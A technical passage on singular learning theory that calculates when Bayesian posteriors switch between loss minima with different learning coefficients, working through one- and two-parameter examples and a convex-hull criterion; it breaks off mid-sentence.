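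The same equation arises in planning experiments. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, compare a null hypothesis, which fixes an effect at one value, with an alternative that gives the effect a normal prior. The Bayes factor is the exponential of a free energy difference. The null hypothesis has no free parameter, so its λ is 0, and the alternative has λ = 1/2. With an estimated effect of 0.2, observations of variance 1, and a prior of variance 1 centered on the null value, the Bayes factor favors the null hypothesis until n is about 121. Making the prior's standard deviation ten times larger adds 2.3 to c and moves the crossing to about 254. For one class of priors, Pawel and Held also solve for the sample size with the Lambert W function, and they too keep the W₋₁ branch.

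### When a switch exists and how much the losing phase holds

W has no real value below −1/e, so the equation has two separate roots only if

n₀ ΔL < Δλ/e

With c = 0 this reduces to ΔL < Δλ/e. For a quartic well against a quadratic one, Δλ is 1/4, so the loss gap must be below 0.092. Using the actual value of c for a = b = 1 raises the limit slightly, to 0.1006. If the gap is any larger, the posterior favors the quadratic well at every n, so it never switches.

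Chen and colleagues treat the case c = 0 by writing the equation as n/log n = Δλ/ΔL. They note that n/log n increases for n above 3, and conclude that a unique solution exists whenever the phase with the lower loss has the larger learning coefficient. But n/log n is at least e for all n above 1, so the ratio Δλ/ΔL also has to exceed e. They omit this condition, but it holds in their experiments, where the ratio is above 50.

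Substituting n = Δλ/ΔL into the odds gives the highest odds that the phase with the higher loss ever reaches:

highest odds = (Δλ/(eΔL))^Δλ × exp(c)

These exceed 1 exactly when the condition above holds. The table gives the results for a = b = 1.

| Loss gap C | Lower root | n at the peak | Highest quartic share | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 5 | 54% | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 25 | 64% | 122 |
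| 0.001 | 0.92 | 250 | 76% | 1,911 |
| 0.000001 | 0.91 | 250,000 | 95% | 3.8 million |

As the loss gap C shrinks, the switching point moves roughly in proportion to 1/C, but the quartic well's highest share of the posterior rises very slowly, because the odds at the peak grow only like C^(−1/4). For that share to reach 90 per cent, the gap would have to be below about 0.000015, and for 99 per cent it would have to be about one billionth.

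*Programs as Singularities* makes the general point that, when Turing machines are inferred from examples, a machine that gives some wrong answers but has a small learning coefficient may dominate a correct one at small to moderate n. How strongly it dominates depends mostly on Δλ. With a loss gap of 0.01 and no difference in constants, the highest odds are 1.7 to 1 for a Δλ of 1/4 and about 5,400 to 1 for a Δλ of 2. With a single parameter, Δλ is always less than 1/2, so the higher-loss phase can't reach high odds unless the gap is tiny or the constants favor it.

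All of these switching points are calculated from the average loss. If the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a normal model with variance 1 and mean √(2K(w)) reproduces this K. At the quartic minimum its mean is √(2C), so the log likelihood ratio between the two minima varies from sample to sample with standard deviation √(2nC). For C = 0.01 and n = 122 that is about 1.6, enough to multiply or divide the odds by five. Individual data sets would therefore switch at quite different sample sizes.

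### How far the constant moves the switch

In this example n₀ collects everything that the constant term contributes:

n₀ = 0.914 × (b/a²) × (prior density at −1 / prior density at 1)⁴

The powers are large because Δλ is small. To convert a factor in the odds into a factor in sample size, we raise it to the power 1/Δλ = 4. The next table keeps C at 0.01 and changes one thing at a time.

| Wells and prior | c | Highest quartic share | Switching point |
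|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 1 | 0.02 | 64% | 122 |
| a = 100 | 2.33 | 95% | 381 |
| b = 5 | −0.38 | 54% | 67 |
| b = 16 | −0.67 | 47% | none |
| prior ten times denser at the quadratic minimum | −2.28 | 15% | none |

Making the quadratic well a hundred times steeper narrows its peak tenfold and delays the switch from 122 to 381 observations. The loss gap and both learning coefficients are the same in all five rows, so a rule that compares only nL + λ log n would put the switch at about 120 observations in every row. This is close for the first row only because a = b = 1 makes the constant nearly zero, and it is wrong for the last two rows, where no switch happens.

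Differentiating the switching equation shows how sensitive n_c is. A small change in c moves the switching point by

(change in c) / (ΔL − Δλ/n_c)

For a = b = 1 and C = 0.01, this is about 126 observations per unit of c, slightly more than the switching point itself. At C = 0.000001, it is about 1.07 million per unit, or 28 per cent of the switching point. The effect of the constant relative to the switching point therefore shrinks with the gap, but only as fast as 1/log n_c.

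The formula also shows that n_c becomes very sensitive to c near the point where the switch ceases to exist, because n_cΔL approaches Δλ there and the denominator goes to zero. Corless and colleagues describe this as ill-conditioning of W near −1/e. Adding 0.1 to c moves the switch by about 10 per cent at C = 0.01 and by about 22 per cent at C = 0.05.

General theorems don't supply this constant. For instance, the expansion of the integral in *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) ends with an unspecified bounded term. Practical approximations don't supply it either. According to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), a version of the Bayesian information criterion for singular models approximates the log marginal likelihood with a bounded error if λ and m are known. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion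 doesn't require them, but its error can grow like √(log n) for singular models. A bounded error doesn't matter for choosing between models as n goes to infinity, but in the first row of the table, an error of one unit in the free energy difference would shift the predicted switch by about as many observations as the switch takes.

### Constants taken from the prior alone

Chen and colleagues take the constants for their small network from the prior density at each critical point. Their prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, so a critical point w* contributes |w*|²/2. This is 6.38 for the hexagon and at least 3.62 for the pentagon, because one of the pentagon's bias parameters can take any sufficiently negative value. The difference is the 2.75 in their switching equation.

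In the two-well example, a normal prior with mean 0 has the same density at w = −1 and w = 1, so this recipe gives c = 0 and a switch near n = 120 for C = 0.01. The true switching point is 122 if a = 1 and 381 if a = 100. The recipe misses this difference because the prior density is the same in both cases.

Leaving out the constant c causes a smaller error in the network because the learning coefficients there differ by more. Chen and colleagues argue that, for the transitions they study, ΔL is about 0.01 and both Δλ and c are about 1. Dividing the switching equation by log n, which is between 5 and 7 for their sample sizes, leaves c with roughly a tenth of the influence of Δλ. For a second transition, from a square with one positive bias to the pentagon, they give Δλ = 2, ΔL = 0.035 and c = 1.62. The predicted switch is at a sample size of about 380 with the constant and about 327 without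 it, a shift of 16 per cent. With Δλ = 1/4, as for the quartic and quadratic minima, a constant of the same size would contribute about as much as the λ term at these sample sizes.

The recipe is more sensitive to the prior's width. When the prior has standard deviation σ, half the squared length becomes |w*|²/(2σ²). Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 therefore multiplies the difference of 2.75 in this term by four, and the predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon moves from 601 to about 1,040.

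Solving the switching equation for its constant gives a rough measure of what the recipe leaves out. The posterior samples show the switch between n = 600 and n = 700. With the pentagon and hexagon values given earlier, c = nΔL − Δλ log n is 2.7 at n = 600 and 4.6 at n = 700. The prior accounts for 2.75, so the steepness of the wells and everything else omitted could add up to about 1.8 in the pentagon's favor, which is a factor of six in the odds. An observed switch therefore constrains the constant only loosely, and its agreement with the predicted 601 doesn't show that the prior is the constant's main source. Chen and colleagues place more trust in transitions at large n, because at low n small changes in the learning coefficients or the constants affect the analysis so strongly that they can't be sure a transition exists.

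## A published one-parameter example that switches near 17 data points

After his equal-loss example in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, Carroll raises the loss at the w = 1 minimum by a small amount C and leaves the quadratic minimum at w = −1 with zero loss. For C = 0.1, he reports that the posterior favors the less accurate minimum at w = 1 until n is about 17, then the more accurate one at w = −1. He explains the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, as measured by λ, which is 1/4 at w = 1 and 1/2 at w = −1.

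Direct integration confirms that the posterior switches near 17 data points. The explanation is flawed, though, because raising the minimum the way Carroll does also gives it curvature, so its learning coefficient is no longer 1/4.

### Solving for the constants

The modified loss is

K(w) = (w+1)²((w−1−h)⁴ − k)

where h and k must make w = 1 a local minimum with loss C. That gives two equations:

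K(1) = 4(h⁴ − k) = C

K′(1) = 4(h⁴ − k) − 16h³ = 0

Substituting the first into the second gives 16h³ = C, so h = (C/16)^(1/3) and k = h⁴ − C/4. For C = 0.1, h is about 0.184 and k is about −0.024.

Differentiating once more gives

K″(1) = 2(h⁴ − k) − 32h³ + 48h² = 48h² − 3C/2

For C = 0.1, the second derivative at w = 1 is 1.63 − 0.15, or about 1.48, so near w = 1 the loss is approximately 0.1 + 0.74(w−1)². The second derivative there is positive for every C between 0 and 128.

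The curvature comes from the factor (w+1)², which slopes upward at w = 1. For the product to be level there, the other factor must slope downward by the right amount. The fourth power is flat only at its center, w = 1 + h, so w = 1 must lie a distance h to the left, where the fourth power's second derivative is 12h².

### The raised minimum is regular

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) applies the volume definition of the learning coefficient at any local minimum, even one without the lowest loss overall, by measuring the loss from that minimum's own value. Near w = 1, the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum's form an interval of half-width about √(ε/0.74), so λ = 1/2 there, as it is at the other minimum.

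With more parameters we often can't read λ off so easily, but the second derivatives still bound it. According to *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, λ is at least r/2, where r is the rank of the matrix of second derivatives, and at most r/2 plus 1/4 for each remaining direction. The proof sketch for the lower bound in the comments changes coordinates so that the loss becomes the sum of a quadratic part and a remainder that depend on separate parameters, then applies the rule for sums. With one parameter and nonzero curvature there is no remainder, and both bounds equal 1/2.

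Carroll's own criterion gives the same answer. He told a reader that a case is regular if K can be written as a full-rank quadratic form near each minimum, and strictly singular otherwise. In another reply he said that the two minima are not both true parameters and are not both regular points with λ = 1/2. He seems to mean the modified loss, since both minima have zero loss in the original. If so, his claim about regular points is wrong for every C above 0 for which w = 1 is a minimum.

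### Four predictions of the switch

The table compares four ways to find where the odds for the minimum at w = 1 fall to even, with C = 0.1.

| Method | Odds for the minimum at w = 1 | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and λ log n only, with λ = 1/4 at w = 1 | n^(1/4) exp(−0.1n) | none |
| Constants from the original wells, 16u² and 4v⁴ | 2.89 n^(1/4) exp(−0.1n) | 17.8 |
| Quadratic approximation at both minima | 5.55 exp(−0.1n) | 17.1 |
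| Numerical integration | | 17.8 |

The first row uses the formulas that Carroll writes beside his example. These give the switching equation 0.1n = (1/4) log n, which has no solution because Δλ/ΔL is 2.5, which is less than e. The two free energies are closest at n = 2.5, where they differ by about 0.02, but they never cross.

The second row keeps the well shapes from the equal-loss example and multiplies the weight of the quartic well by exp(−nC). Its prediction agrees with the integral to within a tenth of an observation, but only because two errors cancel. Moving the center of the fourth power away from w = −1 makes the left well steeper, with b = 22.8 instead of 16, so using 16 overstates that well's weight by 19 per cent at n = 17. The pure quartic also overstates the right well's weight by 19 per cent. Correcting only the left well moves the prediction to 19.9.

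The third row uses the curvature at each minimum directly. With λ = 1/2 at both minima, the log n terms cancel, and the switching equation reduces to nC = c. The constant c is half the log of the ratio of the two steepnesses, 22.8 and 0.74, so c = 1.71 and n = 17.1. This approximation is also cruder than the agreement suggests. At n = 17 it understates the weight of the right well by 6 per cent, but the first correction term in its expansion would add 53 per cent.

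For the last row, integrating exp(−nK) on each side of the barrier at w = −0.27 gives odds of 1.07 at n = 17 and 0.98 at n = 18. Carroll instead integrates within 0.5 of each minimum, which leaves out a little of the right well's outer edge and moves the crossing from n = 17.8 to n = 17.6. Both methods put the switch between 17 and 18, as he reported.

### The shape of the well at the switch

Neither a quadratic nor a quartic describes the right well accurately at n = 17, because the well has a shelf on its outer side. At w = 1.3 the loss is 0.127, while the quadratic approximation gives 0.167. About 64 per cent of the phase's posterior mass lies to the right of w = 1, and the posterior mean within the phase is about 1.09. In their polygon experiment, Chen and colleagues checked that most posterior samples from a phase lay close to the critical point meant to represent it. Here the samples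 would be close to w = 1 but not centered on it.

In a pure power well, n times the average excess loss equals λ, so this quantity can measure how degenerate any well is at a particular n. For the right well at n = 17 it is 0.39, about midway between the quartic value of 1/4 and the quadratic value of 1/2. It approaches 1/2 as n grows, but the quadratic approximation only becomes accurate to 1 per cent near n = 1,000, where the odds for the right well are about 10^(−43).

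The formal coefficient, λ = 1/2, is therefore misleading in the other direction too. It is correct in the limit, but it describes the well accurately only at sample sizes so large that the well has almost no posterior probability.

### What the example shows about λ

Carroll admits the radius of 0.5 is "reasonably large" and says he chose it to make the process visible. In his footnote about low n, he calls the example pathological and points out that the formulas don't depend on the radius. He includes the formulas to convey the idea, which he says the animation verifies.

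The animation shows that a wider well can outweigh a lower loss until n is large enough, but not that a difference in λ causes this. The limiting coefficients are equal, and the formula containing only the loss and λ terms gives no switch.

We can describe the trade-off without λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes the free energy as the posterior average of the total loss plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how much the data have narrowed the distribution. The same identity holds within each phase. At the switch, the average total loss is about 0.5 in the left well and 2.2 in the right. The divergence is larger in the left well by the same 1.7 because the posterior is narrower there, with a standard deviation of about 0.036 compared with 0.195 in the right well. These widths at n = 17 determine the balance,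 and a regular well can be wide simply because it is shallow.

According to the same paper, the asymptotic expansion explains why changes in λ can track phase transitions. Chen and colleagues likewise expect the posterior to move toward lower loss and higher complexity in the generic case. But in Carroll's modified loss, the posterior moves to lower loss while the limiting λ does not change, so an estimate of λ that was accurate at both minima would not show the switch.

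### Smaller loss gaps

Carroll's construction slowly comes closer to his description as C shrinks. The curvature at w = 1 falls roughly like C^(2/3), and the quadratic term dominates over a width of order h, which is proportional to C^(1/3). At the switch, n is roughly proportional to 1/C, so the posterior width of a quartic well shrinks only like C^(1/4). For small C, the posterior is therefore wide compared with the quadratic region, and the well behaves almost like a quartic one. The ratio of the two widths, (4n)^(−1/4) divided by h, rises from 1.9 at C = 0.1 to only 2.8 at C = 0.0001.

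For C = 0.0001, the four methods give these switching points:

| Method | Switching point for C = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| Loss and λ log n only, with λ = 1/4 at w = 1 | 25,400 |
| Constants from the original wells | 36,900 |
| Quadratic approximation at both minima | 38,100 |
| Integration | 36,600 |

The quartic prediction is now within 1 per cent of the integral, and the quadratic one is off by 4 per cent. At the switch, n times the average excess loss in the right well is 0.29, close to the quartic value of 0.25. The minimum is still regular, with K″(1) about 0.016, but the quadratic term would dominate the posterior there only with far more data. Treating the minimum as quartic is therefore more accurate here than using the correct limiting λ.

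### A loss that stays quartic

To raise the minimum without giving it curvature, we can choose the derivative of the loss instead of the loss itself:

K′(w) = A(w+1)(w−s)(w−1)³

with A > 0 and s between −1 and 1. The loss has a minimum at −1, a maximum at s and another minimum at 1. Because the derivative has a triple zero at w = 1, the loss rises from there as a fourth power, whatever the height of the minimum. Set K(−1) = 0. Substituting p = w − 1 then gives the loss at the other minimum:

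K(1) = A ∫ (p+2)(p+1−s)p³ dp from −2 to 0 = A(8/15 + 8s/5)

The two minima have equal loss when s = −1/3, and moving the maximum to the right raises the one at w = 1. Carroll's original equal-loss example is the case A = 6, s = −1/3. Near the minima the loss is approximately

4A(1+s)u² at w = −1, with u = w + 1

K(1) + (A/2)(1−s)v⁴ at w = 1, with v = w − 1

For A = 1 and s = −0.3, the loss gap is 0.0533, and the steepnesses are 2.8 and 0.65. The odds for the quartic minimum are then

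1.91 n^(1/4) exp(−0.0533n)

The odds fall to even at n = 27.7, close to the switch at 27.9 found by numerical integration. This time the learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, and the rule without constants also gives a switch, but at n = 11.4, so the position still depends heavily on the constants. The barrier at w = −0.3 is only 0.264 high, but at the switch n times this height is 7.4, which is enough to keep the two phases separate.

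For a closer comparison with Carroll's modified loss, we can match its gap of 0.1 by setting A = 6 and s = −31/96. This moves the maximum only about 0.01 from its position in the equal-loss example. The steepnesses are 16.25 and 3.97, and the formula predicts a switch at 17.9 data points. Integration gives 18.1, compared with 17.8 for Carroll's loss.

Two losses with the same gap, one with λ = 1/4 at w = 1 and the other with λ = 1/2, therefore switch within half an observation of each other. The switching point alone is not enough to tell which loss produced it. The average loss inside the right well distinguishes them better. Near the switch, n times the excess is 0.26 for the repaired loss and 0.39 for Carroll's. The odds eventually differ as well, because the odds for the repaired loss keep the factor n^(1/4). At n = 1,000 they are about three times the odds for Carroll's loss, but both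 are below 10^(−42).

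## The loss w₁²w₂² against an isolated quadratic minimum

In the one-parameter examples, the multiplicity m was always 1 and the learning coefficients of two minima differed by less than 1/2. With a second parameter, the points of lowest loss can form whole curves, and these curves can cross. The simplest loss with a crossing is

K(w) = w₁²w₂²

on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior. The loss is zero wherever either parameter is zero, so its lowest points form two lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, which cross at the origin. Away from the origin, each line is the floor of a valley with a quadratic cross-section. At w₁ = 0.5 the loss is 0.25w₂², and at w₁ = 0.1 it is 0.01w₂². The valleys therefore flatten out toward the crossing, where all the second derivatives of K are zero.

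### The area where the loss is below ε

The loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| is below s = √ε. The four quadrants of the square are mirror images, so we can work in the one where both parameters are positive. Every point with w₁ < s qualifies, which gives a strip of area s. For w₁ between s and 1, the condition is w₂ < s/w₁, and the area under that curve is s log(1/s). The quadrant has area 1, so the sum of the two pieces is also the prior probability:

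V(ε) = s (1 + log(1/s)) = ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

Comparing this area with the general form c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Levine uses the same example to introduce singular losses and gives the area up to a constant factor.

The logarithm noticeably slows the growth of the volume with ε. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives the scaling rule for m = 1, under which a hundredfold increase in ε would multiply the volume by 10. For w₁²w₂², raising ε from 0.0001 to 0.01 increases V from 0.056 to 0.330, a factor of 5.9.

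### The exact integral

Write t for |w₁w₂|. The calculation above shows that t lies below any given value s with prior probability s(1 + log(1/s)). Differentiating gives the density of t, which is log(1/t) between 0 and 1. The integral over two parameters is therefore an integral over one:

Z(n) = ∫₀¹ exp(−nt²) log(1/t) dt

To evaluate it, extend the upper limit to infinity and start from a Gamma integral with an extra power of t:

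∫₀^∞ t^p exp(−nt²) dt = ½ Γ((p+1)/2) n^(−(p+1)/2)

Differentiating both sides with respect to p puts a factor log t inside the integral. At p = 0 the result is

∫₀^∞ exp(−nt²) log t dt = (√π/4) n^(−1/2) (ψ(1/2) − log n)

where ψ is the derivative of log Γ. Its value at 1/2 is −γ − 2 log 2, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Reversing the sign gives

Z(n) ≈ (√π/4) n^(−1/2) (log n + γ + 2 log 2) ≈ 0.443 n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.96)

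The only approximation was to extend the upper limit, and the resulting error is less than exp(−n)/(4n²). At n = 1 the formula gives 0.870 and the true value is 0.906. At n = 10 the two agree to within one part in five million.

David Kewei Lin, whose one-variable substitution appeared earlier, integrates exp(−nxy) over a box and obtains log n plus a constant, again with an exponentially small error. Shaowei Lin's *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (2011) gives the leading term for any product of powers, and its formula gives the same coefficient, √π/4, for w₁²w₂².

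He obtains it from the average of K^(−z) over the prior. For w₁²w₂² this average splits into two identical factors and equals 1/(1 − 2z)². It becomes infinite at z = 1/2, which is the exponent λ, and the squared denominator gives the multiplicity m = 2. The method also gives the leading coefficient, but the constant 1.96 requires the next term of the expansion around z = 1/2.

### The log log n term

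Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

F = ½ log n − log(log n + 1.96) + 0.81

Watanabe's expansion replaces the middle term with −(m − 1) log log n, which is −log log n here. Both versions have the same limit because 1.96 becomes negligible next to log n, but only very slowly.

| n | log log n | log(log n + 1.96) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.53 | 1.88 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 2.22 | 2.41 | 3.01 |
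| 1,000,000 | 2.63 | 2.76 | 4.96 |

The difference between the two logarithms is roughly 1.96/log n, and it doesn't fall below 0.1 until n is about 130 million.

Estimating λ from the slope of the free energy against log n between n = 100 and n = 10,000 gives 0.385, below the true value of 1/2. Adding log log n to both free energies first raises the estimate to 0.535, and adding log(log n + 1.96) instead gives 1/2.

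The slope at a single n is ½ − 1/(log n + 1.96), which is also n times the posterior average of the loss. It is 0.35 at n = 100 and only 0.44 at n = 1,000,000, so at realistic sample sizes this minimum behaves as if its learning coefficient were smaller than 1/2.

### A mean or a slope written as a product

The simplest statistical model with this loss is a normal distribution with mean √2 w₁w₂ and variance 1, fitted to data that are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is half the square of the model's mean, or w₁²w₂².

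Regression gives the same loss up to a constant factor when the model predicts y = w₁w₂x plus noise and the true slope is zero. K is then w₁²w₂² times the average of x², divided by twice the noise variance. This model is the smallest linear neural network, with one input, one hidden unit and one output. When the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weight can take any value without affecting the prediction. Levine identifies the same mechanism in larger networks, where a zero column in one weight matrix means the corresponding row of the matrix before it can take any value.

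The crossing exists only when the true value is exactly zero. If the true product is s instead, the loss is (w₁w₂ − s)², and the zero set is a hyperbola, whose two branches never meet. Each branch is a smooth curve, so λ is still 1/2 but m drops to 1. The density of the product is nearly constant close to s, which gives

Z(n) ≈ (√π/4) n^(−1/2) log(1/s²)

for large n. This is the formula for the crossing with log n + 1.96 replaced by a fixed number. The logarithm grows until n reaches about 1/s² and then stops. With s = 0.01, that takes about 10,000 observations, so a product that is merely close to zero behaves much like a true crossing until then.

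Shaowei Lin's talk slides, *Singular Learning Theory* (2011), open with a coin version of this loss. Someone flips a coin with a blue side and a red side, then tosses a fair coin if it lands blue, or a coin that comes up heads with probability ω if it lands red. Let y be the probability of red, and let x = 2ω − 1 measure the bias of the coin tossed after red. The overall probability of heads is then (1 + xy)/2. If the true probability of heads is 1/2, the loss is −½ log(1 − x²y²), which is about x²y²/2 near the lines x = 0 and y = 0. The slides pose the integral of e^(−n·loss) over x and y as a puzzle, since the usual Gaussian approximation fails for it, and show that it shrinks like n^(−1/2) log n as the sample size n grows.

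His thesis also has data for this example, 100 tosses with 53 heads. The fair-coin model gives the sequence a probability of 7.9 × 10^(−31). A model with one unknown bias and a uniform prior gives it 1.2 × 10^(−31). The two-coin model with a uniform prior on x and y gives it about 3.3 × 10^(−31), which is 2.8 times the one-bias result despite the additional parameter. The two models can produce the same distributions, but the two-coin prior has an extra factor log(1/|xy|) that favors nearly fair coins. Averaged over the biases that the data support, this factor is 2.8.

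### The switch against an isolated quadratic minimum

The parameter space now consists of two separate squares of equal size, each with half of the prior probability. On one square the loss is 0.01 + w₁²w₂², and on the other it is w₁² + w₂², with w₁ and w₂ measured from the center of that square. We call these phases the cross and the bowl, respectively. The bowl has the lower minimum loss, but its learning coefficient, λ = 1, is twice that of the cross.

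The bowl's integral is the product of two one-parameter integrals. With the prior density of 1/4 within the square, it comes to π/(4n). Dividing the cross's integral by it gives the posterior odds for the cross:

odds = (n/π)^(1/2) (log n + 1.96) exp(−0.01n)

| n | Odds for the cross | Its share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 14.6 | 94% |
| 180 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 458 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 704 | 0.11 | 10% |

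The cross's share of the posterior peaks near n = 66. It falls to 90 per cent at n = 180 and to 10 per cent 524 observations later, which is more observations than it takes to reach the switching point.

Solving the switching equation with different terms included shows what each term of the free energy formula contributes. The second column of results uses a loss gap a hundred times smaller than the first.

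| Terms included | Switch for a gap of 0.01 | Switch for a gap of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| λ log n | 282 | 54,500 |
| λ log n and log log n | 492 | 80,700 |
| λ log n, log log n and the constant terms | 425 | 74,500 |
| Exact integral | 458 | 76,300 |

In *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, Carroll compares regions using only the loss and λ log n. At the larger gap, this rule puts the switch 38 per cent too early. Adding log log n puts it 7 per cent too late. Also including the constant terms, which come from the leading coefficients (√π/4 for the cross and π/4 for the bowl), puts it 7 per cent too early.

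At n = 458, the constants shift the log odds by −0.57, and replacing log log n with log(log n + 1.96) shifts them by +0.28. The errors from omitting both corrections partly cancel, so adding the constants alone barely improves the prediction. At the smaller gap, however, the constants reduce the error from 6 per cent to 2 per cent.

The multiplicity therefore matters in this example. According to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, simulations by Drton and Plummer indicate that the version of the Bayesian information criterion that uses λ and m can perform better than Watanabe's widely applicable version, but few learning coefficients are known for real models. If m is wrong by 1, the free energy is wrong by log log n, which grows without limit but is only about 1.8 at n = 458.

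Sampling noise makes the location of this switch vary between data sets, as it did with one parameter. In the normal model with mean √(2K(w)), the log odds at n = 458 would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 3, and a change of one unit in the log odds moves the switch by about 116 observations. The difference between 458 and 492 is therefore useful for testing the formula but matters little for any one data set.

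### Why the crossing adds a logarithm

The valleys on their own already give an exponent of 1/2. Take the valley along the positive w₁ axis. At a fixed distance w₁ from the crossing, the loss is quadratic in w₂ with steepness w₁², so the one-parameter integral gives the slice a weight of

√π / (w₁ n^(1/2))

Every slice has the same power of n, but slices closer to the crossing have more weight because the valley is shallower there. The weight is proportional to 1/w₁, so integrating over the slices gives a logarithm.

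The slices can't continue all the way to the crossing, because near it the valley becomes as wide as its distance from the origin. This happens at a distance of about n^(−1/4). Integrating 1/w₁ from there to the edge of the square gives ¼ log n. Four arms meet at the crossing, and the prior density is 1/4, so together they contribute

(√π/4) n^(−1/2) log n

which is the leading term of the exact result. The small square at the center, with both parameters within n^(−1/4) of zero, contributes 0.906 n^(−1/2) at every n. This is close to the remaining term, 0.443 × 1.96 n^(−1/2), or 0.870 n^(−1/2), so nearly all of the constant 1.96 comes from the center.

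Each doubling of the distance from the crossing adds the same weight. As n grows, the inner end of the arms moves closer to the crossing, so the number of doublings increases, but only like log n. The crossing would change the exponent only if the weight per doubling grew by a constant factor each time the distance to the crossing halved.

The loss 0.01 + w₁² doesn't depend on w₂, so its minima form a single straight valley. It has the same λ as the cross, but m = 1, and its integral is (√π/2) n^(−1/2). If it replaces the cross, the switch against the bowl comes at n = 297 instead of 458. At n = 458 the cross has about four times the weight of the straight valley, while two parallel valleys that never met would have only twice the weight.

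The logarithm appears only because w₁ and w₂ have equal powers. For w₁²w₂⁴, the valley along the w₁ axis has a quartic cross-section, so its slices have weight proportional to n^(−1/4) w₁^(−1/2). The integral of w₁^(−1/2) down to zero is finite, so the valley's total weight is proportional to n^(−1/4), with no logarithm. The exponent is therefore 1/4, and m is 1.

The multiplicity has the same geometric meaning after a resolution of singularities. Each of the m tied coordinates is zero on a surface, and the integral gains a factor (log n)^(m−1) where those m surfaces meet (*On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics*, 2026). For example, with the three-parameter loss w₁²w₂²w₃², three planes meet at the origin and the factor is (log n)².

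### How slowly the posterior reaches the crossing

Every point on the two lines has the same learning coefficient, λ = 1/2, but only the origin has multiplicity m = 2. Shaowei Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, ranks points by the free energy they produce at large n. Among points with the same λ, the one with the larger multiplicity ranks first, and the first-ranked point determines λ and m for the whole region. The origin therefore determines both for the two lines.

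As n grows without bound, the posterior within the cross also concentrates at the crossing, but extremely slowly. At n = 458, the central square, where both parameters are within 0.22 of zero, holds about a quarter of the cross's posterior weight, and the arms hold the rest. At n = 1,000,000, about 42 per cent of the weight lies where both parameters are within 0.1 of zero. Raising that share to 90 per cent would take roughly 10^39 observations.

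At any realistic sample size, posterior samples from this phase would therefore be spread along two lines. The phase's most singular point gives the correct asymptotic formula but describes poorly where the samples are.

### The size of the square enters the constant

Unlike the boundary around an isolated minimum, the edge of the cross's square still matters at large n, because the arms reach it.

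David Kewei Lin found the same for exp(−nxy), where the side of the box appears in the constant. For w₁²w₂² on a square reaching from −M to M, rescaling the parameters replaces n by nM⁴. If the bowl's square is enlarged or reduced in the same way, the odds become

odds = (n/π)^(1/2) (log n + 4 log M + 1.96) exp(−0.01n)

The switch comes at n = 408 for M = 1/2, n = 458 for M = 1 and n = 544 for M = 10. The prior density at each minimum, the loss gap, and each minimum's values of λ and m are the same in all three cases.

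The same thing happens with a smooth prior that has no edge. If w₁ and w₂ have independent standard normal priors, the integral can be done over the whole plane, and for large n it is

Z(n) ≈ (1/(2√π)) n^(−1/2) (log n + 4 log 2 − γ)

The leading coefficient is √π times the prior density at the crossing, as for the uniform prior, but the constant added to log n is now 2.20 and depends on how the prior falls off along both lines. The method Chen and colleagues used for their polygons takes the constant term from the prior density at a single critical point, so it would miss the effect of this falloff.

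## Which combinations of loss and learning coefficient produce a switch

The cross had the smaller λ and the bowl had the lower loss, so each could dominate the posterior at some sample size. Other combinations of λ and loss are possible, and a model can have more than two minima. We can compare these cases by plotting each minimum as a point, with its learning coefficient λ on the horizontal axis and its loss L on the vertical axis.

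For now keep only the leading terms of the free energy, nL + λ log n. Dividing by n doesn't change which minimum has the lowest value, so the winner is the point with the smallest

L + sλ, where s = log n / n

Points that tie at a given n lie on a straight line of slope −s. The winning point is the first one such a line touches as it moves up from the lower left. For n above e, s falls as n grows, from 0.37 at n = e to 0.046 at n = 100 and 0.0009 at n = 10,000, so the line gradually flattens toward horizontal.

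### Only corners of the convex hull can win

Suppose the point P lies on or above the segment between two other points, A and B. Then for some t between 0 and 1,

λ_P = tλ_A + (1 − t)λ_B and L_P ≥ tL_A + (1 − t)L_B

The score L + sλ is linear in L and λ, so P's score is at least t times A's score plus (1 − t) times B's. This weighted average can't be below the smaller of the two scores, so P can't beat both A and B at any n. The only minima that can have the lowest score outright are the corners of the lower-left edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take around all the points.

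The line is never steeper than −1/e, so an edge steeper than that produces no switch, and the minimum at its upper end never wins, even though it is a corner. With two minima, a switch requires ΔL < Δλ/e, the condition from the switching equation.

Chen and colleagues derive a related rule for sequences of switches, assuming that the constant terms are equal. If one phase gives way to a second at n₁, and the second to a third at a larger n₂, then n₁/log n₁ and n₂/log n₂ equal the ratios Δλ/ΔL for the two steps. Because n/log n grows for n above e, the second ratio is larger, so each switch reduces the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before. When loss is plotted against λ, the path runs down and to the right and becomes less steep with each switch.

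Statisticians use the same geometry to choose how many changes to allow in a data series. Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014), in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, add a penalty β for each segment, so the penalized loss for each number of changes is a straight line in β. The best choice at each β is the lowest line. In their example, 9, 11, 12, 14 and 15 changes are never the best choice for β between 5.5 and 11. Users of their method can set β freely, whereas the sample size fixes the posterior's s.

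*Data-driven calibration of penalties for least-squares regression* (2008) gives an algorithm that finds all the corners without drawing anything. Translated to minima, it works backward from infinite n:

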